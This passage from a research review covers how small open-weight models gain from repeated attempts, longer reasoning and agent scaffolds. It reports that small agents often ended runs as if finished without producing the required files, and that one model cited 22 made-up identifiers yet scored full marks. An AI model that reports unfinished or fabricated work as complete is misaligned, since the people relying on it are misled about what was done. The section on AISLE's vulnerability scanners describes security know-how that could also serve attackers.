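This method scored 446.75 out of 600, just above the gold threshold of 438.3. Submitting 50 of the same candidates at random scored 300, and ranking the groups by a majority vote on outputs scored 314. Correct programs are rare on problems this hard, so agreement among candidates is poor evidence that they are right. Having the model compare programs in pairs worked much better, even though the model comparing them was no stronger than the one that wrote them. The tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the candidates. The gold-medal score comes from a single run, so the narrow margin could partly be luck.

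The smaller gpt-oss-20b, which does fit on a home graphics card, fell short of gold even when Samadi and colleagues removed the submission limit and counted the best of its 5,000 candidates. No selection method could have reached gold, because the candidates did not include the necessary programs.

A small model crossed the threshold a year later, after further training. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, started from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. With one attempt per problem, it scored 130 points on the same 2025 contest. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger open-weight model, followed by practice with automatic marking, raised this score to 291. The team then ran five rounds of attempts, which brought the score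 to 468. In each round, the model wrote up to 200 programs per problem, the software submitted ten varied ones, and the model received their official scores before the next round.

Ficek and colleagues found that training raised the score more than perfect selection did. Even when they counted the best of 200 programs on each subtask, the original model scored only 272, which was less than the trained model scored in one attempt. A related model with 550 billion parameters gained more from the feedback. It scored 344 after the first round, behind the small model's 361, but finished at 502. All these results rely on official scores for partial solutions, and few users working on a new problem have feedback that informative.

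### Where the capability lies

A program that writes random tokens has some chance of writing any proof. With unlimited attempts and a proof checker that never makes a mistake, it would solve every problem that has a proof. Its coverage would be higher than any language model's, even though it contains no mathematical knowledge.

This is absurd because of the number of attempts it would take. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, random guessing produces a particular 100-token proof about once in 10^500 attempts. Even if a billion billion different proofs would work, it would take about 10^482 attempts to find one, which is more than 1,600 doublings of the number of attempts. A model that finds a proof once in a hundred attempts is fewer than seven doublings from success. Nearly all of the capability is therefore in the model's weights, and extra attempts add only the last small part. A thousand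 attempts is about ten doublings, which helps a lot if the model is already close to success but is useless otherwise.

The answer changes if the verifier can tell, after each token, whether the proof is still on the right track. The random program then needs about 100,000 tries for each token, or 10 million for the whole proof, which an ordinary computer could manage. In this case, all the mathematical knowledge is in the verifier. Liu and colleagues' small models fall between these extremes, because a larger reward model guided their steps but they still had to write steps worth choosing. With the best help available, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 76.4% on MATH-500, while the 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.0%.

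The random program also needs a perfect verifier. If the checker wrongly passed one attempt in a billion, practically every proof it accepted would be wrong. Stronger models can use less accurate verifiers. If a model is right half the time, tests that pass 2% of its wrong answers are good enough, because 98% of the answers that pass are correct.

A claim about what a small model can do with repeated attempts therefore means little unless it also names the verifier and the budget. The developer publishes only the model, but for software and formal mathematics, anyone can also download compilers, test tools and proof checkers. Where checking an answer takes an expert or a laboratory experiment, most of the work remains after a graphics card has produced thousands of candidates, because they still have to be checked.

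## Longer reasoning by a single model

A user can have a small model work through one long chain of reasoning to a single answer, using the same compute as many separate runs. Each step in this extended reasoning can build on earlier steps or correct them, and the user doesn't have to choose between attempts.

Most models need special training to use that length well. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model without such training, rarely writes more than about 1,000 tokens on a competition problem.

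### Training a model to reason at length

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can teach a model to reason at greater length. The model attempts each problem several times, software checks only the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. If attempts that double-check an intermediate result succeed more often, the model will gradually double-check more, and its working will grow longer. Wu cites DeepSeek's open-weight R1-Zero, whose accuracy and reasoning length rose together during training.

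A developer can also train a small model to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model writes out its working for a set of problems, and the small model learns to predict that text. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* (2026) reports that MobileLLM-R1, an open-weight model with 950 million parameters and this kind of training, scored 15.5% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. OLMo-2, an open-weight model with 1.48 billion parameters and no such training, scored 0.6%.

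### Setting the length at use

Reasoning models write a special token to mark the end of their reasoning and then give the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks its tokens, so they can change where the reasoning ends. To cap the reasoning, the software inserts the token once the budget runs out, and the model has to answer based on its reasoning so far. To extend the reasoning, the software replaces the token with a word such as "Wait" each time the model produces it, and the model continues.

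Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) named this technique budget forcing in *s1*. They also tried stating a token limit in the prompt, but their model kept to it in only two of five evaluation runs because it could not reliably count its tokens.

### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to train a good reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a closed Google model write out its reasoning for each. They removed questions that Qwen2.5 models of 7 or 32 billion parameters could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 data-center graphics cards and produced s1-32B, whose weights are public.

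| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After training, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The model solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 before training, 15 after it, and 17 with budget forcing, in which software stops the model from ending its reasoning and makes it continue. The much-quoted rise from 50% to 57% with budget forcing is a difference of two problems, which could easily be chance. The gain leveled off after six forced continuations, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

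Wu tested the parts of this recipe separately on AIME 2024. When Wu capped the length, accuracy rose with the number of tokens in all four models that could be capped, including two without long-reasoning training. This rise mostly reflects how much accuracy a model loses when the software cuts it off early, so it provides little evidence of whether the model can do better than it does when left alone.

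Forced continuation had much weaker effects. When Wu repeatedly added "Wait" to s1's output, the score rose at the fourth addition and fell at the fifth, because the model kept switching between answers. Over three runs, two additions raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 13.3% to 15.6%, while an open-weight model of the same size with much more reasoning training stayed at 77.8%. In the four models Wu tested this way, 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same after the first "Wait", and some models repeated their earlier solution. A user who doesn't know the right answer also can't tell when to stop adding the word.

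The same untrained model scored 26.7% in one study and 13.3% in the other. The studies used different prompts and settings, and the gap between these scores is larger than any gain from "Wait".

### VibeThinker-3B

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and first trained it to imitate stronger models. In the second stage of this training, they kept only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems on which their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model failed at least three-quarters of the time.

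Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then programming, then science. It gave the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time, because the model learns little from problems it always or never solves. Xu and colleagues found that starting with a short length limit damaged the model's long reasoning and that raising the limit later did not fully repair it, so they allowed about 64,000 tokens from the start. A later stage slightly increased the reward for shorter correct solutions in mathematics.

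The table compares the result with those of other open-weight models. HMMT 2025 is a mathematics contest, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with automatic tests.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
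| gpt-oss-20b | about 21 billion | 90.2 | 76.7 | 61.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| VibeThinker-3B with CLR | 3 billion | 97.1 | 95.4 | 80.6 | – | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 97.9 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |

With no help at inference time except space to reason, VibeThinker-3B roughly matches a model more than 200 times its size on three of the four mathematics and programming tests and comes within two points of it on the fourth. It trails the larger model by 12 points on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on broad knowledge.

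Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can be compressed into few parameters, whereas factual knowledge needs many. The table only partly supports this. Qwen3.5-4B is barely larger than VibeThinker-3B, yet it scores 6 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 28 points lower on IMO-AnswerBench. So the choice of training material probably explains some of the gap in knowledge.

The row marked CLR shows results with an added inference method, claim-level reliability assessment. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem and extracts five key claims from each. The same model then judges each claim true or false, and the attempt's weight is the share judged true, raised to the fifth power. An attempt with all five claims judged true has a weight of 1, one with four has 0.33, and one with three has 0.08. A weighted vote then picks the answer. The method adds about 3 to 6 points on the mathematics tests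 in the table and uses more than 32 times the tokens of a single attempt. Xu and colleagues don't report what a plain vote among the same 32 attempts would have scored, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking the claims.

Long reasoning is practical for a model as small as VibeThinker-3B. TerraBytes' *VibeThinker-3B*, a copy of the developers' notes for users, recommends allowing 60,000 to 100,000 tokens on a set of problems harder than the International Mathematical Olympiad. Based on the layer sizes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, an independent commentary, the cache for 100,000 tokens would take about 3.4 GiB. The weights and cache would easily fit together on an RTX 4090.

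### Contamination and narrow training

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains that small models' reasoning scores are easy to inflate. On a 30-problem AIME, each problem is worth more than 3 points, and two runs that differ only in their random choices can differ by 15 points. Some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory because their training data contained them. Even training on random rewards can raise Qwen models' scores, though Llama and OLMo models don't show this effect. Both s1 and VibeThinker-3B are based on Qwen models, so a higher score after training does not prove that the particular recipe caused it.

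Xu and colleagues averaged 64 runs on most of the mathematics tests, which removes most of the effect of luck in a single run, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. They removed training examples that shared stretches of text with the test problems. Such filters can miss paraphrases, and the AIME 2026 problems were public well before the report came out in June.

The VibeThinker-3B paper's best evidence against memorization is a test on eight LeetCode programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. With four attempts at each of 32 problems, VibeThinker-3B passed the hidden tests 123 times out of 128. Two closed models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 122 and 128 times, respectively. The problems were too recent to appear in most of the training data, but easy enough that eight of the 14 models tested passed more than 90% of the time.

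Even if none of the problems leaked, the training targeted this type of task. According to the independent commentary, the comparison scores come from various reports instead of one shared test procedure, and nobody has measured how much each training stage contributed. The developers write that they did not train the model to use tools or work as an agent, and they advise against using it for either. Its contest scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform inside a scaffold.

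### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

As reasoning gets longer, accuracy typically rises and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Accuracy falls partly because errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors 37% of the time, and a chain of 300 steps only 5%. Chains with very few steps are also less accurate, because each step has to do too much.

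It isn't clear whether small models need longer reasoning than large ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that the best reasoning length shrinks as models become more capable. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found the reverse on HiToM, a test of reasoning about what other people believe. An open-weight Qwen model with 8 billion parameters did best with a cap of 1,000 tokens, and one with 32 billion with a cap of 2,000. On another test of the same skill, the larger model did best with 1,000.

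Models also reach correct answers and then abandon them. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted an open-weight Qwen3 model after every step on AIME 2025 problems and made it answer. Its final answers were correct 58.3% of the time, but it gave a correct answer at some point on 91.7% of the problems. With no reasoning, it scored 25.0%. The 91.7% is a form of coverage, since picking the right moment to stop would require the answer key. In their tests on models that also process images, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps nearly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

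Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar measurements in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, using six open-weight models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They cut each reasoning chain off at many places and sampled 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy had fallen 9 points by the end of the chain. The drop was under 2 points on MATH-500 and 17 points on GPQA Diamond.

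Choosing the peak afterwards exaggerates the loss. If a model had a constant 50% chance of answering correctly throughout a chain, the best of 32 such measurements would still be about 75% by luck. Even so, the models could match their full-length accuracy with 14% of the tokens if they stopped at ideal points, or with 35% if each question had an ideal cap. The published stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of these ideals.

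Long reasoning may be a result of a model's difficulty with a problem as well as a cause of errors. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt padded with irrelevant numbers. With five of these distractions, the open-weight DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. Accuracy did not drop this way when they varied the length by asking R1 for more or less reasoning, so R1 may have written more because it was already having difficulty. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect the same of s1, whose longer solutions were more often wrong. But asking for more reasoning can also lower accuracy, as it did on the counting task for the closed model Claude Opus 4, which fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%.

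### Gains in the weights and gains from the user's compute

A model trained to reason at length can improve both from the training and from the extra tokens it generates. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) estimates how much each contributes by comparing the closed reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model that was probably its base, both of undisclosed size. On the hardest MATH problems, the reasoning model scored 34 points higher. It scored only 6 points higher when it wrote as little as the base model, and the other 28 points came as its reasoning grew up to 30 times longer. Ord therefore attributes 82% of the gain to inference compute. The same calculation gives 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock AIME.

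Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated an even split. They measured the effect of training by switching the model's reasoning off, but Ord points out that the model still wrote about twice as much as the base model. Some of the gain they attributed to training therefore came from longer outputs.

These percentages depend on counting the training first and the extra length second. Wu's results suggest that counting them in the other order would attribute nearly all the gain to training. Forcing the untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue raised its score by about 2 points. Most of the gain requires both training and length, since the trained model, s1, falls to zero if the cap on its reasoning is tight enough. Ord's figures are still useful as a measure of how much a user loses by not using long reasoning.

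A release decision depends more on who can still change the result after publication. Anyone who downloads a reasoning model can let it finish its working, so its full-length score is part of the capability the developer releases. Testing with a tight cap on reasoning length will underestimate the model. Testing at full length captures most of the benefit of extended reasoning, because forcing the model to continue past that point adds little reliable improvement. VibeThinker-3B gains a further 3 to 6 points on mathematics, but the user has to run the 32 attempts and the checking.

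In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses results from OpenAI's closed models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. If small models follow the same pattern, further progress from reinforcement learning will depend heavily on users paying for longer reasoning.

Further training complicates the division because users can do it too. Alibaba published the models behind both s1 and VibeThinker-3B, and other people trained them to reason at length. For Alibaba, all of the resulting gains are post-release enhancements. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the 1,000 examples used to train s1 only activated an ability the model already had from its original training. This training took about seven hours of computing on a single data-center GPU. A developer who publishes a capable small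 model without reasoning training should therefore expect someone else to add it.

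## What a scaffold adds to a small model

A model works only from the text it receives, however long it reasons. A scaffold connects the model to files, programs and other sources, and controls what text it receives at each step. Scaffolds range from short scripts to large products with memory, several roles for the model and their own rules for when a task is finished.

### The loop and its parts

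Most scaffolds are built around a loop of acting and observing, often called ReAct. The software sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as one that reads a file. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. The loop lets a model correct a wrong guess after seeing the result, but it can't make the model respond sensibly. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran an open-weight model with 0.75 billion parameters in a simple scaffold called pi. On one task, the model requested a directory listing 274 times, almost always in identical words. Every request failed, and the error messages eventually filled the model's 32,000-token context window.

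Tools let ordinary software do what small models do badly, such as exact arithmetic. The model still has to write a valid request, and some scaffolds make this harder than others. For example, mini-swe-agent accepts only replies that contain a command in a particular format. In Wang and Huang's tests, repeated format errors occurred in 15 of 18 runs with the 0.75-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, 15 with the 1.9-billion one and 16 with the 4.7-billion one, but in none with a 3.7-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family. Among these four open-weight models, the errors varied by family rather than size.

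Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. It can supply facts that a small model has not stored, but the model may still depart from them. For one task, Wang and Huang gave a 0.75-billion-parameter model 18 bibliographic records. In their own scaffold, Mingbird, the model cited 28 article identifiers, of which 22 were not in the records. In another scaffold, pi, it cited exactly the 18 it had been given. Both runs received full marks because the scoring software did not check the identifiers.

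Memory stores notes outside the model's context window and returns them when they seem useful. This helps a model that loses track of its progress, if it can interpret the notes. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a simple memory controlling a simulated household robot. After putting one pillow in place, the model mistook it for the next one to move, and kept picking it up and putting it down.

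Summarizing or trimming old text keeps a long task within a short context window, which saves memory on a home graphics card, but it can remove a detail the task needs. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested a rule that shows a small model only the last 2,500 characters of a command's output. In one task the important lines came earlier, and the average score fell from 1.00 to 0.35. The model didn't look for the missing lines and wrote three error messages that were not in the log.

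Splitting a task gives the model a shorter problem at each step, but the model usually has to write the plan itself, and a bad plan spoils every later step. Mingbird can hand parts of a task to separate runs if the plan lists at least four unfinished items. This never happened with a 2-billion-parameter model because its plans were too short and generic.

A scaffold that checks a model's output before accepting it catches unfinished work, which is a common problem with small models. In the *Harness Leverage* tests, 127 of 357 runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as if the work were complete. Software can easily check that a file exists or that a program runs, but it can't easily check that a report is right. Two reviewers read 34 pieces of work that had received full marks, and both judged the content of eight to be wrong.

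### Five scaffolds on one graphics card

Wang and Huang's *Harness Leverage* study is the most direct evidence on very small models. They ran four open-weight models in five scaffolds on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. In 18 tasks, the models had to produce files such as reports, cleaned data and working scripts, and software scored each result from 0 to 1.

| Model size | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
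|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

In Mingbird, the smallest model scored higher than the 1.9-billion-parameter model did in any other scaffold. It also scored slightly higher than the 4.7-billion-parameter model did in OpenCode, but that result is uncertain because two further measurements of the smallest model in Mingbird gave 0.503 and 0.431. The earlier *Mingbird* study found a similar effect on different tasks, with an open-weight 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scoring 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the next-best scaffold.

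Wang and Huang built Mingbird and wrote the tasks, and the comparison favors their design. Mingbird is for small models on Windows computers, while several of the scaffolds it was compared with were designed for stronger models. In 11 of its 18 runs with pi, the smallest model wrote a Unix-style file path that failed on the test machine. Part of Mingbird's lead therefore comes from suiting the machine and the model. Users can get the same benefit by choosing a scaffold that suits their own machine and model.

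Switching off all six of Mingbird's final checks lowered its score by at most 0.117, and at every model size the difference could have been chance. The researchers had expected these checks to explain Mingbird's lead. In the earlier study, a similar set of checks raised the score of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma by 0.152, a clearer effect. Only telling the model to check its files did not close the gap between scaffolds.

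A rule that blocks repeated actions mattered much more for the smallest model. Without it, the average score fell by 0.411, and on eight of the 18 tasks the model no longer produced any required file. Each task had only one run with the rule and one without, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but on every task where the run without the rule produced a file, the run with it did too. The rule stops the model from using its whole budget on one failing action but adds no knowledge of the tasks, so a test without such a rule can miss tasks the model can do.

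### Whether stronger models gain less

A weaker model might gain more from a scaffold because it makes more mistakes for the scaffold to prevent. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered this prediction in advance and tested it on five closed models of undisclosed size. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that can require searching the web, reading files and running code. Starace used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each.

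The three scaffolds were an ordinary ReAct loop, one that gave the model three roles in turn (a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress), and one that had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold narrowed for more capable models, as predicted, from 25 percentage points for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus, the strongest model, gained the most, answering 56% correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles.

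The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault at the model's provider. Counting those attempts as failures halves it to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference. The pattern did not extend to other companies' models either. On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

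A scaffold can also make a weak model worse. Writing the plan first lowered Haiku's accuracy on the easier questions to 22.6%, about 23 points below its accuracy with its best scaffold. A plausible explanation for the overall pattern is that a strong model needs little help with easy questions, but on hard ones it has room to improve and can follow a complicated procedure. A weak model may have room to improve but be unable to follow the procedure.

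Results on software repair are mixed too. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of tasks depending on the scaffold, while its successors Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. The spread seems to shrink as models improve, though the narrow range for Opus may mean only that all the scaffolds in that comparison suited it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison of two scaffolds in which the gap was still 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairly recent closed model at the time, and nearly 48 for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. The survey also reports that more complicated scaffolds were not reliably better, and that a minimal one with well-chosen tools did nearly as well as full-featured systems.

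### How far a scaffold closes the gap between models

Chen and colleagues swapped memory, planning and self-correction modules in and out of the same basic scaffold. Their main test was a simulated delivery job scored by hourly profit. With well-matched modules, open-weight Qwen models of 9 billion and 27 billion parameters came closer to stronger closed models. Using more tokens did not reliably help, and different setups of the 9-billion-parameter model earned very different profits at similar token budgets.

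The benefit of a module depended heavily on the model. MemoryBank, which stores raw events along with summaries and general lessons, raised the profit of the closed GPT-5 mini in a ReAct loop from 8.54 to 30.67. The same change raised the profit of an open-weight Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 0.00 to 2.90. Another form of memory, a running list of useful advice, lowered the Qwen3 model's profit to −2.89.

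Training the 4-billion-parameter model on the delivery job raised its profit in the plainest scaffold from −3.07 to 5.80. Adding structured memory after training did not raise profit further, perhaps because the model had learned to work without it. When the training included summaries of past actions, the advice list helped, and profit reached 8.27. Users can train an open-weight model to suit their scaffold, so testing the original weights in that scaffold may underestimate what the model and scaffold can achieve together.

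Models using the same scaffold can still perform very differently. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI agents could improve a small base model's score on a benchmark in ten hours on one data-center graphics card. All the agents in this comparison used the OpenCode scaffold. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the average score to 21.6%. Two open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, reached 7.5% and 7.2%, no better than the 7.5% that the base models scored unmodified.

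The same experiment also shows that a poorly matched scaffold can badly hurt a strong model's performance. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in the company's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode. Most of the OpenCode results come from single runs, and no small model served as an agent, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is for small models. They do show that a scaffold can hide a capability, and that a scaffold that works well for some models may not help others. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that used the same type of scaffold, some models could use a larger token budget and others could not.

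### Small models and a frontier model's discoveries

The strongest claim for scaffolds comes from the security company AISLE. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist Stanislav Fort, argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

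Fort isolated the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples and gave it to eight models, most of them open-weight, which answered without tools. All eight recognized the simpler flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Only one model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, fully explained the subtler flaw. The open-weight Qwen3-32B called the code with that flaw safe, and gpt-oss-20b also did poorly on it.

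A reader then pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the code, and when Fort tested this, it did so in all three runs. A model that reports a flaw in both versions every time can't help its user tell them apart. Of the six models that Fort ran three times on each version, only gpt-oss-120b was right every time.

Fort acknowledged that isolating the code made the task easier and that some prompts hinted at what to consider. Critics saw this as the main problem. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which also sells security software, argues that finding a flaw is far harder than confirming one somebody else has found. Semgrep tested five models on the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in the single function, with eight runs per model each time. Three were closed flagships, and the other two were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, which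 Semgrep classes as open-source.

When given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. When given just the function, all three flagships recognized the simpler flaw in every run, and Qwen 3.6-plus recognized it in seven of eight. This supports the objection that narrowing the search was a large part of the task. But the flagships also failed on the whole file, so the difficulty was not limited to small or open models.

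### AISLE's scan of whole codebases

Fort's reply, *System Over Model*, describes a scanner that doesn't need a person to pick out the relevant code. For each file, a model first writes a briefing on what the code does. In a second request, the scanner asks for flaws and provides worked examples of common kinds. The model then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner runs these steps on each file separately, without a loop in which the model chooses what to do next.

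Fort ran it on the core of the FreeBSD operating system, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. That run, a scan of a second operating system and all the tests cost under $100 in total. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the model's own review. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of AI coding assistants. Several proved to be real bugs, and the system's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time he wrote. He does not say what share were false alarms.

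This answers part of the objection, but the model that scanned the whole system was gpt-5.4-nano, a closed OpenAI model of undisclosed size. Fort tested the open-weight models only on individual files known to contain a flaw. gpt-oss-20b found the simpler of Anthropic's two flaws in two of three runs and raised no false alarms in three runs on the repaired version. Qwen3-32B found the flaw once and raised one false alarm. The extra review may explain why gpt-oss-20b did much better on repaired code than in the first study. Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complicated flaws that AISLE's full product finds.

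In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran the same scanner on a larger piece of the system, about 50 files. The test used two open-weight models small enough for a home graphics card, gpt-oss-20b and Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Both initially missed the known flaw. In repeated tests on the relevant file, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17, and gpt-oss-20b's review accepted it in 11 of 14 tries, so the first misses were partly bad luck.

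False alarms were a more lasting problem. Gemma's scan of the 50 files produced 30 reports, but clearbluejar read them all and found only one real defect. Gemma then checked the reports again and cut them to five, and a similar check cut gpt-oss-20b's reports from 21 to four. When clearbluejar added the known flaw to the reports, this check kept it. A person still had to check the remaining reports.

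In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE has since reported more than 200 published flaws found with widely available or open-source-derived models. That total doesn't separate small models from large ones, or the scaffold's effect from that of further training. In a later reply to critics, Fort credited cheaper models that had been fine-tuned for the task and placed in a good scaffold. The dispute is mainly about finding flaws, but Anthropic's claim also covered exploiting them. In the first study, Fort asked models to reason about exploitation but did not test whether they could carry it out, and he accepted that exploitation may depend more on frontier models.

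### Organizing the work or supplying part of the answer

A scaffold can help a model by organizing its work or by supplying part of the answer. A rule against repeated actions organizes the work, as does a loop that sends every file through the same steps. Neither contains anything about the particular problem, so the model still has to solve it. A scaffold that gives the model only the function with a flaw supplies part of the answer. Success then shows that the model can recognize the flaw, but not that it could have located it without that help.

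Many scaffolds do some of both. The prompts in Fort's scanner contain general security knowledge, including examples of common flaws. This probably explains part of the difference from Semgrep's test, in which much larger models received a plain request and mostly failed on the same file. The knowledge did not come from the small model, but users don't need to have it, because AISLE published the scanner. Unlike a hint about one known flaw, general expertise written into a scaffold can help anyone who downloads it to check other programs. The same applies when a stronger model writes the scaffold.

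One way to tell a reusable gain from an answer hidden in the scaffold is to finalize the scaffold before running it on problems whose answers its designers did not know. AISLE's first study does not meet this standard. Even the scanner's success on Anthropic's flaw is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fort built the scanner after that flaw was public. The discovery of new bugs in FreeBSD does meet the standard, but a closed model found them. Wang and Huang's tasks partly meet it, because they used new files and checks, but each was modeled on a task from an earlier set that the researchers already knew.

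The best evidence in the AISLE dispute of what an open-weight model can do on a home graphics card comes from Gemma, a 31-billion-parameter model. Using a published scaffold and no hint, Gemma produced 30 reports, one of which described a real defect. It was not the flaw clearbluejar was looking for, and the developers had not yet fixed it. However, clearbluejar had to read all 30 reports to learn which one was right.

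## Measuring how much extra compute is worth

More attempts, longer reasoning and better scaffolds raise different scores by different amounts, so comparing them requires a common measure. Percentage points alone can mislead, because going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of tasks a model completes, while going from 50% to 52% increases it by only 4%. Researchers mostly use three measures: the points a model gains at a given budget, the size of the larger model it matches, and the extra training compute that would have had the same effect.

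### Points gained and models matched

A gain in points, like the score itself, depends on the test procedure. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which five open-weight models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems and then chose one to submit. The models had between 80 billion and 748 billion parameters, so none would fit on a home graphics card. On average, they scored 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt, mostly because they often failed to return a usable choice. When the software submitted the first available program in those cases, the same set of programs scored 3.6 points higher than a single attempt. When the software ignored the models' choices and picked from that set the program that passed the most examples in the problem statement, the gain was 6.8 points.

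The size of the larger model that a small model can match is an easier measure to picture. Liu and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a verifier beat an open-weight model 135 times its size that answered once. But this ratio depends heavily on which large model the researchers choose. VibeThinker-3B, a newer open-weight model, roughly matches the mathematics performance of a model more than 200 times its size without any added method, because of how its developers trained it. A size ratio therefore mixes the effect of extra compute with that of better training.

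### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed expressing every improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. Suppose an enhancement raises the benchmark score of a model trained with compute C, and a similar model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raises the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would.

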